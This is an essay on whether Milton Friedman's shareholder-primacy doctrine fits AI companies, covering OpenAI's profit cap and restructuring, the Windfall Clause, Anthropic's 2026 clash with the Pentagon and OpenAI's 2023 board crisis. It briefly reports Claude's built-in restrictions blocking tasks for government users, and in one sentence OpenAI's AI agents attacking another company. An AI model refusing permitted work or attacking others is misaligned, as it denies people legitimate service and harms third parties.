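# The Friedman doctrine and AI companies' public-benefit commitments

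## What did Friedman argue, and does it apply to AI companies?

The Friedman doctrine is the view that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits while following the law and ethical custom. In *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for The New York Times Magazine, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) used it to criticize executives who spoke of a duty to fight inflation, pollution or poverty. It became one of the standard statements of shareholder primacy, the rule or norm that directors should run a company for its shareholders' benefit.

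Several AI companies have made promises that look like the opposite of what Friedman recommended. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it capped its investors' returns, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those it affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Researchers have also proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI firms would commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large future profits. Friedman asked whether the people who run a company have any business making such promises, a question that comes before the legal ones of whether the promises are lawful and enforceable.

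### Two arguments in one essay

Friedman's agency argument starts from the claim that only people can have responsibilities, so if "business" owes society something, some particular person must owe it. In a large corporation that person is the executive, who works for the owners. The executive's job is to run the business as the owners wish, which usually means "to make as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules" of society. Executives may give to a church or refuse to work for certain firms, but then they spend their own money and time. An executive who holds down a price to fight inflation, or cuts pollution further than the law and the company's interests require, spends other people's money. It is the stockholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages drop.

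Friedman's legitimacy argument is that an executive who spends stockholders', customers' or workers' money in ways they would not have chosen is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it. Democracies check those powers through elections, legislatures and courts. No such checks apply to the executive, who acts, in Friedman's phrase, as "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist." Stockholders choose executives because executives serve stockholders. Friedman concluded that if executives serve public goals instead, that reason no longer holds, and they should be chosen through a political process, like other civil servants.

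Owners can settle the first argument by agreeing to the spending, but this doesn't settle the second, because their agreement cannot give an executive authority over anyone else.

Friedman also argued that running a company well does not make an executive an expert on inflation, so he may not know which sacrifice would help reduce it. The executive is also unlikely to be able to keep making such sacrifices, because stockholders can fire him, and customers and employees can leave for competitors "less scrupulous in exercising their social responsibilities." AI companies compete for the same investors and engineers, so they are a fair place to test this prediction about rivalry.

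Friedman also answered people who say, as many in AI now do, that a problem is too urgent to wait for legislation. He thought such people had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and wanted to get their way undemocratically. He thought it should be hard for good people to do good, because the same obstacles stop evil people from doing evil.

### The exceptions

Friedman's doctrine is less absolute than its reputation suggests. He required companies to compete openly and "without deception or fraud." He accepted spending that serves a company's long-run interest, such as amenities for a town where it is the main employer, even if the company presents the spending as a matter of conscience. On that view, an AI developer whose safety work wins customers is pursuing profit. Friedman also held that an individual proprietor has the right to give up returns for a cause, because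 he is spending his own money. The proprietor may impose some costs on employees and customers, but Friedman thought these would tend to be minor because a proprietor is much less likely than a large corporation to have monopoly power.

Early in the essay, Friedman briefly makes the exception that matters most for AI companies. Owners "may have a different objective" from profit, and may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose such as a hospital or a school. Its manager then answers to them for the services it provides. OpenAI originally fit this exception easily. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* recounts how Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to Elon Musk in a 2015 email that powerful AI would be better housed in a nonprofit than at Google. OpenAI incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit that December.

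A for-profit company with a mission fits Friedman's hospital example less neatly, because a hospital's donors expect no return, whereas Anthropic's investors expect one and get the mission as well. But his general remark, that managers should do what their employers want, is broader than that example. If a company told investors about its mission before they invested, they chose that objective, and managers who pursue it are doing what their employers asked. One difficulty is that a manager with two goals can excuse failure at one by pointing to the other, whereas part of the profit rule's appeal was that it gave a plain test of an executive's performance. Another is that the argument depends on disclosure before investment, so investors have a grievance if managers later change the terms they accepted.

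Stockholders' consent can therefore answer the agency argument, but it answers only the part of the legitimacy argument that concerns their money. Customers and employees have agreed to less, and people outside the company who are affected by its decisions have agreed to nothing. Friedman could dismiss the proprietor's effect on others because a small owner has little power over them. That reason is much weaker for the companies that build the most capable AI models, because there are only a handful of them.

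Some commentators have applied these questions to OpenAI. A December 2025 essay in The Conversation discussed the company in relation to both Friedman and Karl Marx. In *Profit or Purpose?*, an April 2025 Chicago Booth podcast episode, the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean discussed OpenAI with Rose Chan Loui of UCLA. Chan Loui asked whether philanthropy should take its share of the money and leave, or whether following the purpose mattered more. Zingales was already one of Friedman's more careful critics, in a dispute that began well before 1970.

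### Whom do managers serve?

Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust* (1931) that managers hold their powers for the benefit of shareholders. E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932) that a corporation performs a social service as well as making profits, and that managers may properly consider workers, customers and the public. Berle answered that loosening the duty to shareholders leaves managers accountable to no one unless somebody first offers a clear and enforceable set of duties to those other groups. In the 1950s he conceded that Dodd's side had won, at least for the time being. His objection still applies with some force to a company that promises to benefit humanity, because humanity has no obvious way to complain.

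Dodd's position grew into the stakeholder view, that directors should also serve employees, customers and others whom the company affects. R. Edward Freeman gave it its modern form in *Strategic Management* (1984). In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, appeared to adopt it. Its 1997 statement had put stockholders first; in the new one, 181 executives committed themselves to all their stakeholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita were sceptical. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) they asked the signatories' companies whether the board had approved the decision to sign, and of the 48 that replied, 47 said it had not. An executive who thought the statement changed the company's purpose would presumably have asked the board. (The law leaves directors more room than either camp's slogans suggest, whatever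 an association declares.)

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accepted that managers work for shareholders but denied that shareholders want only money. Someone who pays extra for a cleaner car still cares about clean air after buying shares in an oil company. Friedman's position implies that the company should earn what it can and shareholders should give to the causes they like. That works well for, say, a donation to an opera house, which a shareholder can make as cheaply as a company can. It can fail when production itself causes harm that is cheaper to prevent than to repair.

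Suppose a company could add $10 million to its market value by selling a product that will poison a river. Cleaning the river would cost $25 million, and the shareholders would together give up $18 million to have it clean. If the company sells the product, the shareholders won't pay for a clean-up that costs more than it is worth to them, so the river stays poisoned. They are then $8 million worse off than if the company had not sold the product, and paying for the clean-up would have left them $15 million worse off. By maximizing its market value, the company has made its shareholders worse off by their own valuation. If the clean-up cost only $4 million, Friedman's division of labour would work, because the company could sell the product and the shareholders could pay to clean the river and still be $6 million better off.

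Hart and Zingales use the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who fear mass shootings would do better to stop the sales than to take the profit and donate it to gun control. With AI, the harm can be even harder to reverse. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it run), it cannot recall the copies, and no later donation will undo the release.

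Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on such matters. Friedman had already objected to something close to this in 1970, when activist stockholders were pressing General Motors to take on social aims. He complained that some stockholders were trying to make others pay for causes against their will. Disclosing a mission in advance meets that objection better than a vote does, since people who disagree can decline to invest. But both establish only what the owners want, not that anyone else should accept the owners' judgment on a public question. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government fell out over two such questions.

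### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also said that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing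 law did not anticipate.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people, "not unelected tech executives," would determine the destiny of the armed forces.

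That is very close to the legitimacy argument, and it has some merit. How a country fights and whom it watches are among the most public matters of policy. On surveillance, Anthropic also gave the kind of reason a legislator would give, that the law had a gap and the company's terms would cover it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call in real time for permission whenever they wanted an exception to one of the limits. A company that rules on exceptions case by case during operations is doing something close to government administration. But Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage terms, and Amodei had said publicly that military decisions belong to the Department and not to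 private companies.

Anthropic can also be seen as declining a sale. In Friedman's account of the market, people make a deal only if they benefit from it, and nobody had to buy Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one of them, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time of the break. The owners' money was at risk, since Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Its investors could complain under the agency argument, but they had put their money into a company with a declared public purpose, and Anthropic maintained that dropping the limits would erode that purpose. The point about weapons was also partly about quality, and a company needs no theory of social responsibility to refuse to sell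 a product for a use it isn't fit for.

The second account seems closer to the truth, with one reservation. Anthropic wanted to keep selling, but with conditions on what the buyer did afterwards, and such conditions restrict a buyer's conduct more than a refusal to sell does. How much more depends on the alternatives. As long as other capable suppliers will sell without the conditions, the conditions bind only a buyer who accepts them. If one supplier were far ahead, or all of them insisted on the same terms, a private usage policy would start to work like a law, and Friedman's objection would be much stronger. But the availability of rivals also means that Anthropic's refusal may have changed who supplied the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon could do.

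The courts have dealt with a different question, what the government may do to a company that refuses. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic, holding that the Department could choose any vendor but that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, ruling under a different statute, decided against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. He cited occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked tasks for government users, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Lin had given little weight to what appear to be the same episodes. The blocked tasks involved a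 health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and in the overseas dispute Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection.

The majority came closest to Friedman when it said that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That is hard to dispute as a rule about what the military should buy, but it doesn't mean that a company has to sell. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

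Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A follower of Friedman ought to find that prospect at least as troubling as anything in Anthropic's terms of service. Friedman's idea of a market depends on the right to refuse a deal, and he warned in 1970 that talk of social responsibility would bring "the iron fist of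 Government bureaucrats" down on business.

### Where the rules are missing

Friedman could tell executives not to pursue public aims because he expected government to pursue them. In *Friedman's Legacy* (2020), Zingales argued that profit-seeking serves society if companies face real competition and cannot write their own rules, if the state corrects harms that prices don't reflect, and if contracts can cover everything that matters. With a new technology, the state's ability to correct harms is almost always in doubt, because legislators have not yet seen them.

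One reading of the doctrine is that a company may sell whatever the law does not forbid, and citizens who dislike the result should change the law. Hegseth took this position in a memorandum of January 9, 2026, which required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the Department buys AI services. This reading has the advantage of keeping elected people in charge, and some history supports it. Pollution was Friedman's usual example of a problem supposedly too urgent to leave to politics, and within four months of his essay the United States had a new Environmental Protection Agency and a far stronger Clean Air Act.

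But Friedman's reply to people who find the political process too slow assumes that they have already failed to persuade a majority. This is unfair to someone who raises a danger on which the legislature has never voted. In this dispute, the customer was the executive branch. The President is elected, and his administration had made its wishes plain, but Congress writes the rules on surveillance, and Friedman himself objected to combining powers that a constitution keeps apart. The administration's insistence on "all lawful uses" does not show what Congress would have decided about a capability it had not considered.

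Friedman's other limit, ethical custom, doesn't clearly fill the gap, because he never explained how to recognize a custom or what to do before one exists. When a company is the first to refuse a use that the law allows, its executives will always seem to be acting on private conscience. If other companies follow, the refusal becomes a custom, and under the doctrine, executives should then respect it. Friedman clearly approved of persuading legislators, and Anthropic has publicly supported more regulation of AI. Until such laws pass, older statutes determine what is lawful, and a company that sells its AI for any lawful use has made a choice about surveillance and weapons, just as a company that refuses those uses has.

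## Can a company promise away its future profits?

Under Friedman's agency argument, executives may give profits away if the owners agree. That agreement is easiest to get before there are any profits to fight over, and both the Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap rely on this. The clause remains a proposed contract. OpenAI kept its cap for six years and then replaced it.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

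The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out the details in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, with some funding from OpenAI. Their trigger is a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because a fixed dollar figure would go out of date if AI made the economy grow quickly. They treat profits above about 1% as a windfall. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06%, and Saudi Aramco was the only company they found above 0.1%.

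The rates rise in brackets, like income tax. In the paper's illustration, a company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

A company whose profits equal 2% of world product owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes one hundredth, which is 0.009% of world product, and on the last 1% it owes a fifth, which is 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of world product, or roughly 10% of the company's profits. If world product were $100 trillion, the company would earn $2 trillion and give away $209 billion. The small payments in the second bracket are there partly for legal reasons, since a company that has made them for years will struggle to argue that it never meant the promise to be binding.

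### Would the law let directors sign?

A shareholder could object that directors have no right to make such a promise. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it serves. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, lets a company give to charity, but the gift must serve the company's interests in some way. This requirement is easy to satisfy because, under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that shareholders had challenged corporate giving in seven cases and lost them all.

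Delaware also requires a gift to be reasonable in size. Its courts take guidance from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. The one Delaware case on this question, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, concerned Occidental Petroleum's gifts to a museum. One valuation put them at 7% of the company's net income and another at 15% to 17%. The court approved the gifts as "within the range of reasonableness" without deciding which valuation was right.

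O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a Windfall Clause by its expected cost on the day the directors sign it. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which had been worth about $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was probably reasonable when the company made it, even though it looks wildly excessive in hindsight.

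O'Keefe and colleagues also estimate the cost. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world product might be $268 trillion. It would then owe $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost of the promise at about $650 million. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. The $650 million estimate is too low, because they multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method for a 10% cost of capital is to divide by 1.1, which gives about $1.1 billion. The assumed 1% matters much more, because a company with a 10% chance of a windfall would face ten times the cost. The defence is therefore strongest for companies that nobody expects to earn a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this and call the project time-sensitive.

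In return, the company starts to benefit as soon as it signs. The promise could win over customers and help with hiring, since many AI researchers want to work for a responsible employer. It might also make governments less inclined to tax the company heavily or seize it. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, is a loose precedent. It made so much from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalization, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined, not wanting to draw attention to the size of the profits.

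This legal defence stays inside Friedman's doctrine, since he accepted spending that serves a company's long-run interest. It protects directors who sign because the promise is cheap and good for business, and it does much less for directors who want to make an expensive promise because they think it is right. (Directors of a PBC have more room, because they must weigh a public purpose anyway.)

The defence is weakest when the payment falls due. Under the illustrative brackets, the payment passes 10% of profits once profits exceed about 1.9% of world product, and a shareholder could then ask a court to stop it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede the odd possibility that signing was lawful but paying is not. They think a Delaware court would still refuse to block the payment, because blocking it would take contractual rights from an innocent recipient. When shareholders of the pipeline company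 El Paso challenged its merger agreement, the court thought they would probably win but would not rewrite the deal at the buyer's expense. The reasoning is plausible, but no court has applied it to a gift of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Friedman's legitimacy argument would apply even if the payment were lawful. A body that gave out $209 billion a year would have a bigger budget than most governments, and nobody would have elected it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes set by democratic institutions are often more legitimate. They still prefer the clause in some circumstances, because a national tax would mostly benefit the company's home country and a global tax looks politically infeasible. They suggest that the public could elect some of the people who distribute the money. That would partly answer Friedman's complaint, but the clause would still leave the company in control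 of the AI.

### Ways out

A company about to owe such sums would look hard for ways to avoid paying, but some are easy to block. If the clause was legally binding, a Delaware company couldn't lawfully pay its shareholders first, because it may pay dividends only out of what is left after its liabilities. Moving profits to subsidiaries wouldn't work if the contract counted their profits too. Selling the AI at its full value wouldn't work either, because the price would count as profit.

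A company might avoid the clause by selling a promising business unit early. John Bridge, a law student, studied the clause under English law in a series of posts and shelved the project in 2023. A commenter on the first post described a shareholder who believes, as few others do, that one business unit has a 30% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder persuades the company to sell the unit to a firm that has not signed the clause, in exchange for that firm's shares, and to distribute those shares to its own investors. The charity would then have to convince a judge that a unit with ordinary profits was about to earn more than 1% of world product.

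In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge found that English company law was no great obstacle to such a promise. Courts there overturn a board's decision only if it was made in bad faith or no reasonable director could have made it, and they set no fixed limit on the size of gifts. Contract law was more worrying because English courts are reluctant to enforce broad duties of good faith, so a company might legally be able to follow the clause's wording while defeating its purpose.

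Bridge went further in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, arguing that a company would often do better to break the promise than to keep it. A company that keeps the promise is certain to pay, while one that breaks it may pay nothing and at worst will probably pay about the same amount plus legal fees. Courts award no damages for losses they consider "remote speculation", and many judges would see a future windfall that way. They also won't order a company to perform a contract if that would mean breaking another one with an innocent buyer. The problem is serious for early sales, but less so if the company has already reported a windfall and simply refuses to pay, because the loss is then easy to prove.

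In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike objected more broadly that lawyers have to write the clause now, on a small budget, and it has to survive an attack by a company with trillions of dollars at stake. Leike imagined a company with annual profits of $11 trillion and thought it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause. That figure is too high, because no company would spend more than it owed, and this one would owe about $2.3 trillion under the illustrative brackets if world product were $100 trillion. The imbalance is still enormous, although legal spending on that scale would presumably have sharply diminishing returns.

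### Would rivals sign together?

A company that is alone in signing away future profits may lose investors to rivals that don't. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They tentatively suggest paying the charity in shares that rank behind those of new investors, and they admit that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked when companies would want to sign a windfall clause as a group. They used an existing model of an AI race in which each company chooses how careful to be, and more care makes it slower. The fastest company wins, and its level of care is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Companies take less care because winning is worth more than losing. If the winner must donate the whole prize, winning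 and losing are worth the same, so no company gains by taking less care.

In the main example, two companies each regard a rival's victory as half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, the risk of disaster in the model is 23%, and each company can expect about 58% of the value of a safely won prize. If both pledge the whole prize, the risk falls to zero and each company receives whatever value it places on the donation. A company should therefore sign if it values the donation at roughly 60% or more of what the money would be worth if it kept it. The case for signing is stronger in more dangerous races. Companies that later learn who is ahead rarely want to scrap the clause, though the leader may want to weaken it.

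These findings depend on the strong assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that a disaster hurts all of them equally, and that the winner pays what it promised. Leike and Bridge doubted the last of these. A company run for its shareholders might also value a donation at far less than 60%. Getting every competitor to sign carries a legal risk too. Bridge thought it unlikely, but possible, that British regulators would treat a heavily publicized industry-wide clause as an anti-competitive practice, which would make it void. Bridge advised against loud publicity, but a company that follows this advice gives up much of the goodwill that made signing worthwhile.

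No company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. As of 2019, O'Keefe had pitched the idea only informally, and reactions were generally positive. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, mentions no such clause in its comparison of eight developers' structures.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI built a limit on investors' returns into the stakes it sold them. When it set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, it announced that first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment and that the nonprofit would own everything above that (OpenAI, 2019). Investors couldn't complain that the company was giving away their money, because they had never had a claim to returns above the cap. The nonprofit would not have to prove in court that a windfall was coming.

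TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after it had returned $1 billion. If the stake would be worth $5 billion without a cap, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. If it would be worth $800 million, the nonprofit would get nothing.

Fortune (2019) reported that later investors had different caps and that Microsoft was not in the first round. OpenAI negotiated the caps separately with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Sam Altman describing the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". With a cap of nine times the investment, someone who invested $10 million would keep $90 million of the same $5 billion. OpenAI never fully disclosed the caps, so outsiders cannot work out how much it had to earn before the nonprofit received anything.

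Altman explained the point of a limit in 2020. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture almost unlimited value, and "that is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the later restructuring, quotes the remark.

In May 2025, Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI would drop its cap on investors' profits. In the letter, which OpenAI (2025) published, he wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not with many strong companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most work as well as people.) This reason is weak on its own, because when many companies compete, each is less likely to earn a windfall, so a cap on windfalls should cost investors less. He also wrote that OpenAI expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps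 trillions. That need explains the decision better, because investors could put their money into competitors that had no cap. Friedman predicted this pressure from rivals in 1970.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares in the company, a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that mark, the more shares it receives. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but doesn't give a formula.

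### The same windfall under both arrangements

Because the caps are secret, a comparison needs an invented figure. Suppose the capped claims of investors and employees came to $1 trillion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would get whatever the company is worth above that, and under the new ones it would get 26% of the company's total value.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26% stake |
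|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion, plus the warrant |

The Foundation does better with shares than under the cap as long as the company is worth less than about 1.35 times the capped claims, whatever those claims were. Above that point the cap is better, and the difference soon becomes large. The warrant narrows it only if the company's value rises tenfold from its 2025 valuation, to about $5 trillion. To match the cap at $20 trillion, the warrant would have to lift the Foundation's share from 26% to 95%. OpenAI says the Foundation is positioned to become the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success, but the Foundation needs only a little more than 27% to overtake Microsoft's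 original stake.

Even a small chance of a windfall can make the cap more valuable on average. If the company will be worth either $1 trillion or $20 trillion, and the warrant is left out, the cap gives the nonprofit more in expectation once the chance of the larger outcome reaches about 2%. This supports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's objection in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit was giving up the bulk of the company's profit interests for a minority stake. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also said that questions remained about the deal's fairness.

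OpenAI has a good argument on its side, though. Under the cap, every new investor's claim came ahead of the nonprofit's. OpenAI expected to raise several hundred billion dollars, and each $100 billion raised at a cap of ten times would have put another $1 trillion ahead of the nonprofit. New investors also dilute the nonprofit's 26% stake, but they aren't paid before it. The shares also have value now, and the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrives. At the end of 2025 its holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The nonprofit made about $41 million in grants that year.

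The nonprofit's 26% stake also entitles it to a larger share of profits than the Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets would take from any company earning less than a tenth of world product. But the nonprofit gave up a much larger claim on the profits from extreme success, which is the case the cap was meant for. This required no loophole, because the nonprofit owned everything above the cap and its board voted unanimously to accept the new terms.

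## Has anyone been able to hold OpenAI to its mission?

No shareholder could sue the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit when it gave up its claim to everything above the profit cap, because a charity has no shareholders. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general have standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court. Both have tried to control OpenAI, and so has Elon Musk, as a donor. Since OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company in July 2026, California has also turned to laws that apply to any business.

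### Five days in November 2023

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, the nonprofit's board also controlled the for-profit company. The directors chose their own successors, could dismiss the chief executive, and owed their duties to the charity's purposes. Investors had no vote, and few company boards have been so independent of their investors. OpenAI advised investors on its website to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and one subsidiary's partnership agreement gave the charitable purposes priority over profit.

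On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The only reason they gave in their public statement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that evening.

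Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees released a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

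The employees had money at stake. They had been about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt, though it went ahead a few months later. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people. Its structure restrained ordinary investors, but it also depended on scarce engineers and on Microsoft for computers, and had given both large stakes in its future profits. The staff's threat to leave fits Friedman's prediction about employees.

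It is less clear that the dispute was about profit. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave the staff no examples. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified at Musk's trial in 2026 that Altman had misled them. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board, found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It thought they had acted within their authority, but hurriedly and without hearing Altman's side.

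Candour was relevant to the mission, since directors can't supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. But nobody asked the staff to give up money for safety. They heard that the board had fired a popular leader for reasons it wouldn't explain, and many might have signed the letter even if they'd had no shares to sell. So the episode is poor evidence of what OpenAI's employees would do if profit and the mission openly conflicted.

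The attempt to remove Altman is better evidence about the board's power. Directors who dismiss a chief executive still need people who will work for the replacement. If the board had made a good public case, it might have kept more of the staff, but Microsoft would still have offered them jobs. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", because Altman stayed and the people most worried about safety left.

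### What the attorneys general obtained

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert into an ordinary PBC. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Berle feared that no one could hold managers to account if they served everyone, but in this case Jennings could act on the beneficiaries' behalf.

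In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold shares but lose control. In May 2025, it said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The two officials did not save the profit cap, and they may not deserve all the credit for the reversal, since Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign were pushing for the same result. But they were the ones who could have sued on the charity's behalf.

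In October 2025 Jennings announced that she would not object to the revised plan, and Bonta signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* with the nonprofit (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The agreement gives the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain describes that right as non-exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's consent to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or create most new kinds of shares that carry votes for directors. These powers depend on a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board may give up.

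On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' returns. That is a stronger duty than a PBC's directors normally have. On other matters they balance the mission against investors' returns, so much depends on what counts as a safety issue. Holding back a model that could help hackers is clearly a safety decision. Executives could more easily present a decision to launch before a rival as commercial, even if it shortens the testing.

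The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

Bonta can take a dispute over any of these terms to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. A judge could easily apply some terms, such as a requirement that a second Foundation director stay off the company's board. It would be much harder to prove that directors had secretly considered profit when they made a safety decision. A promise to keep taking "measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" is so loose that almost any measure would satisfy it.

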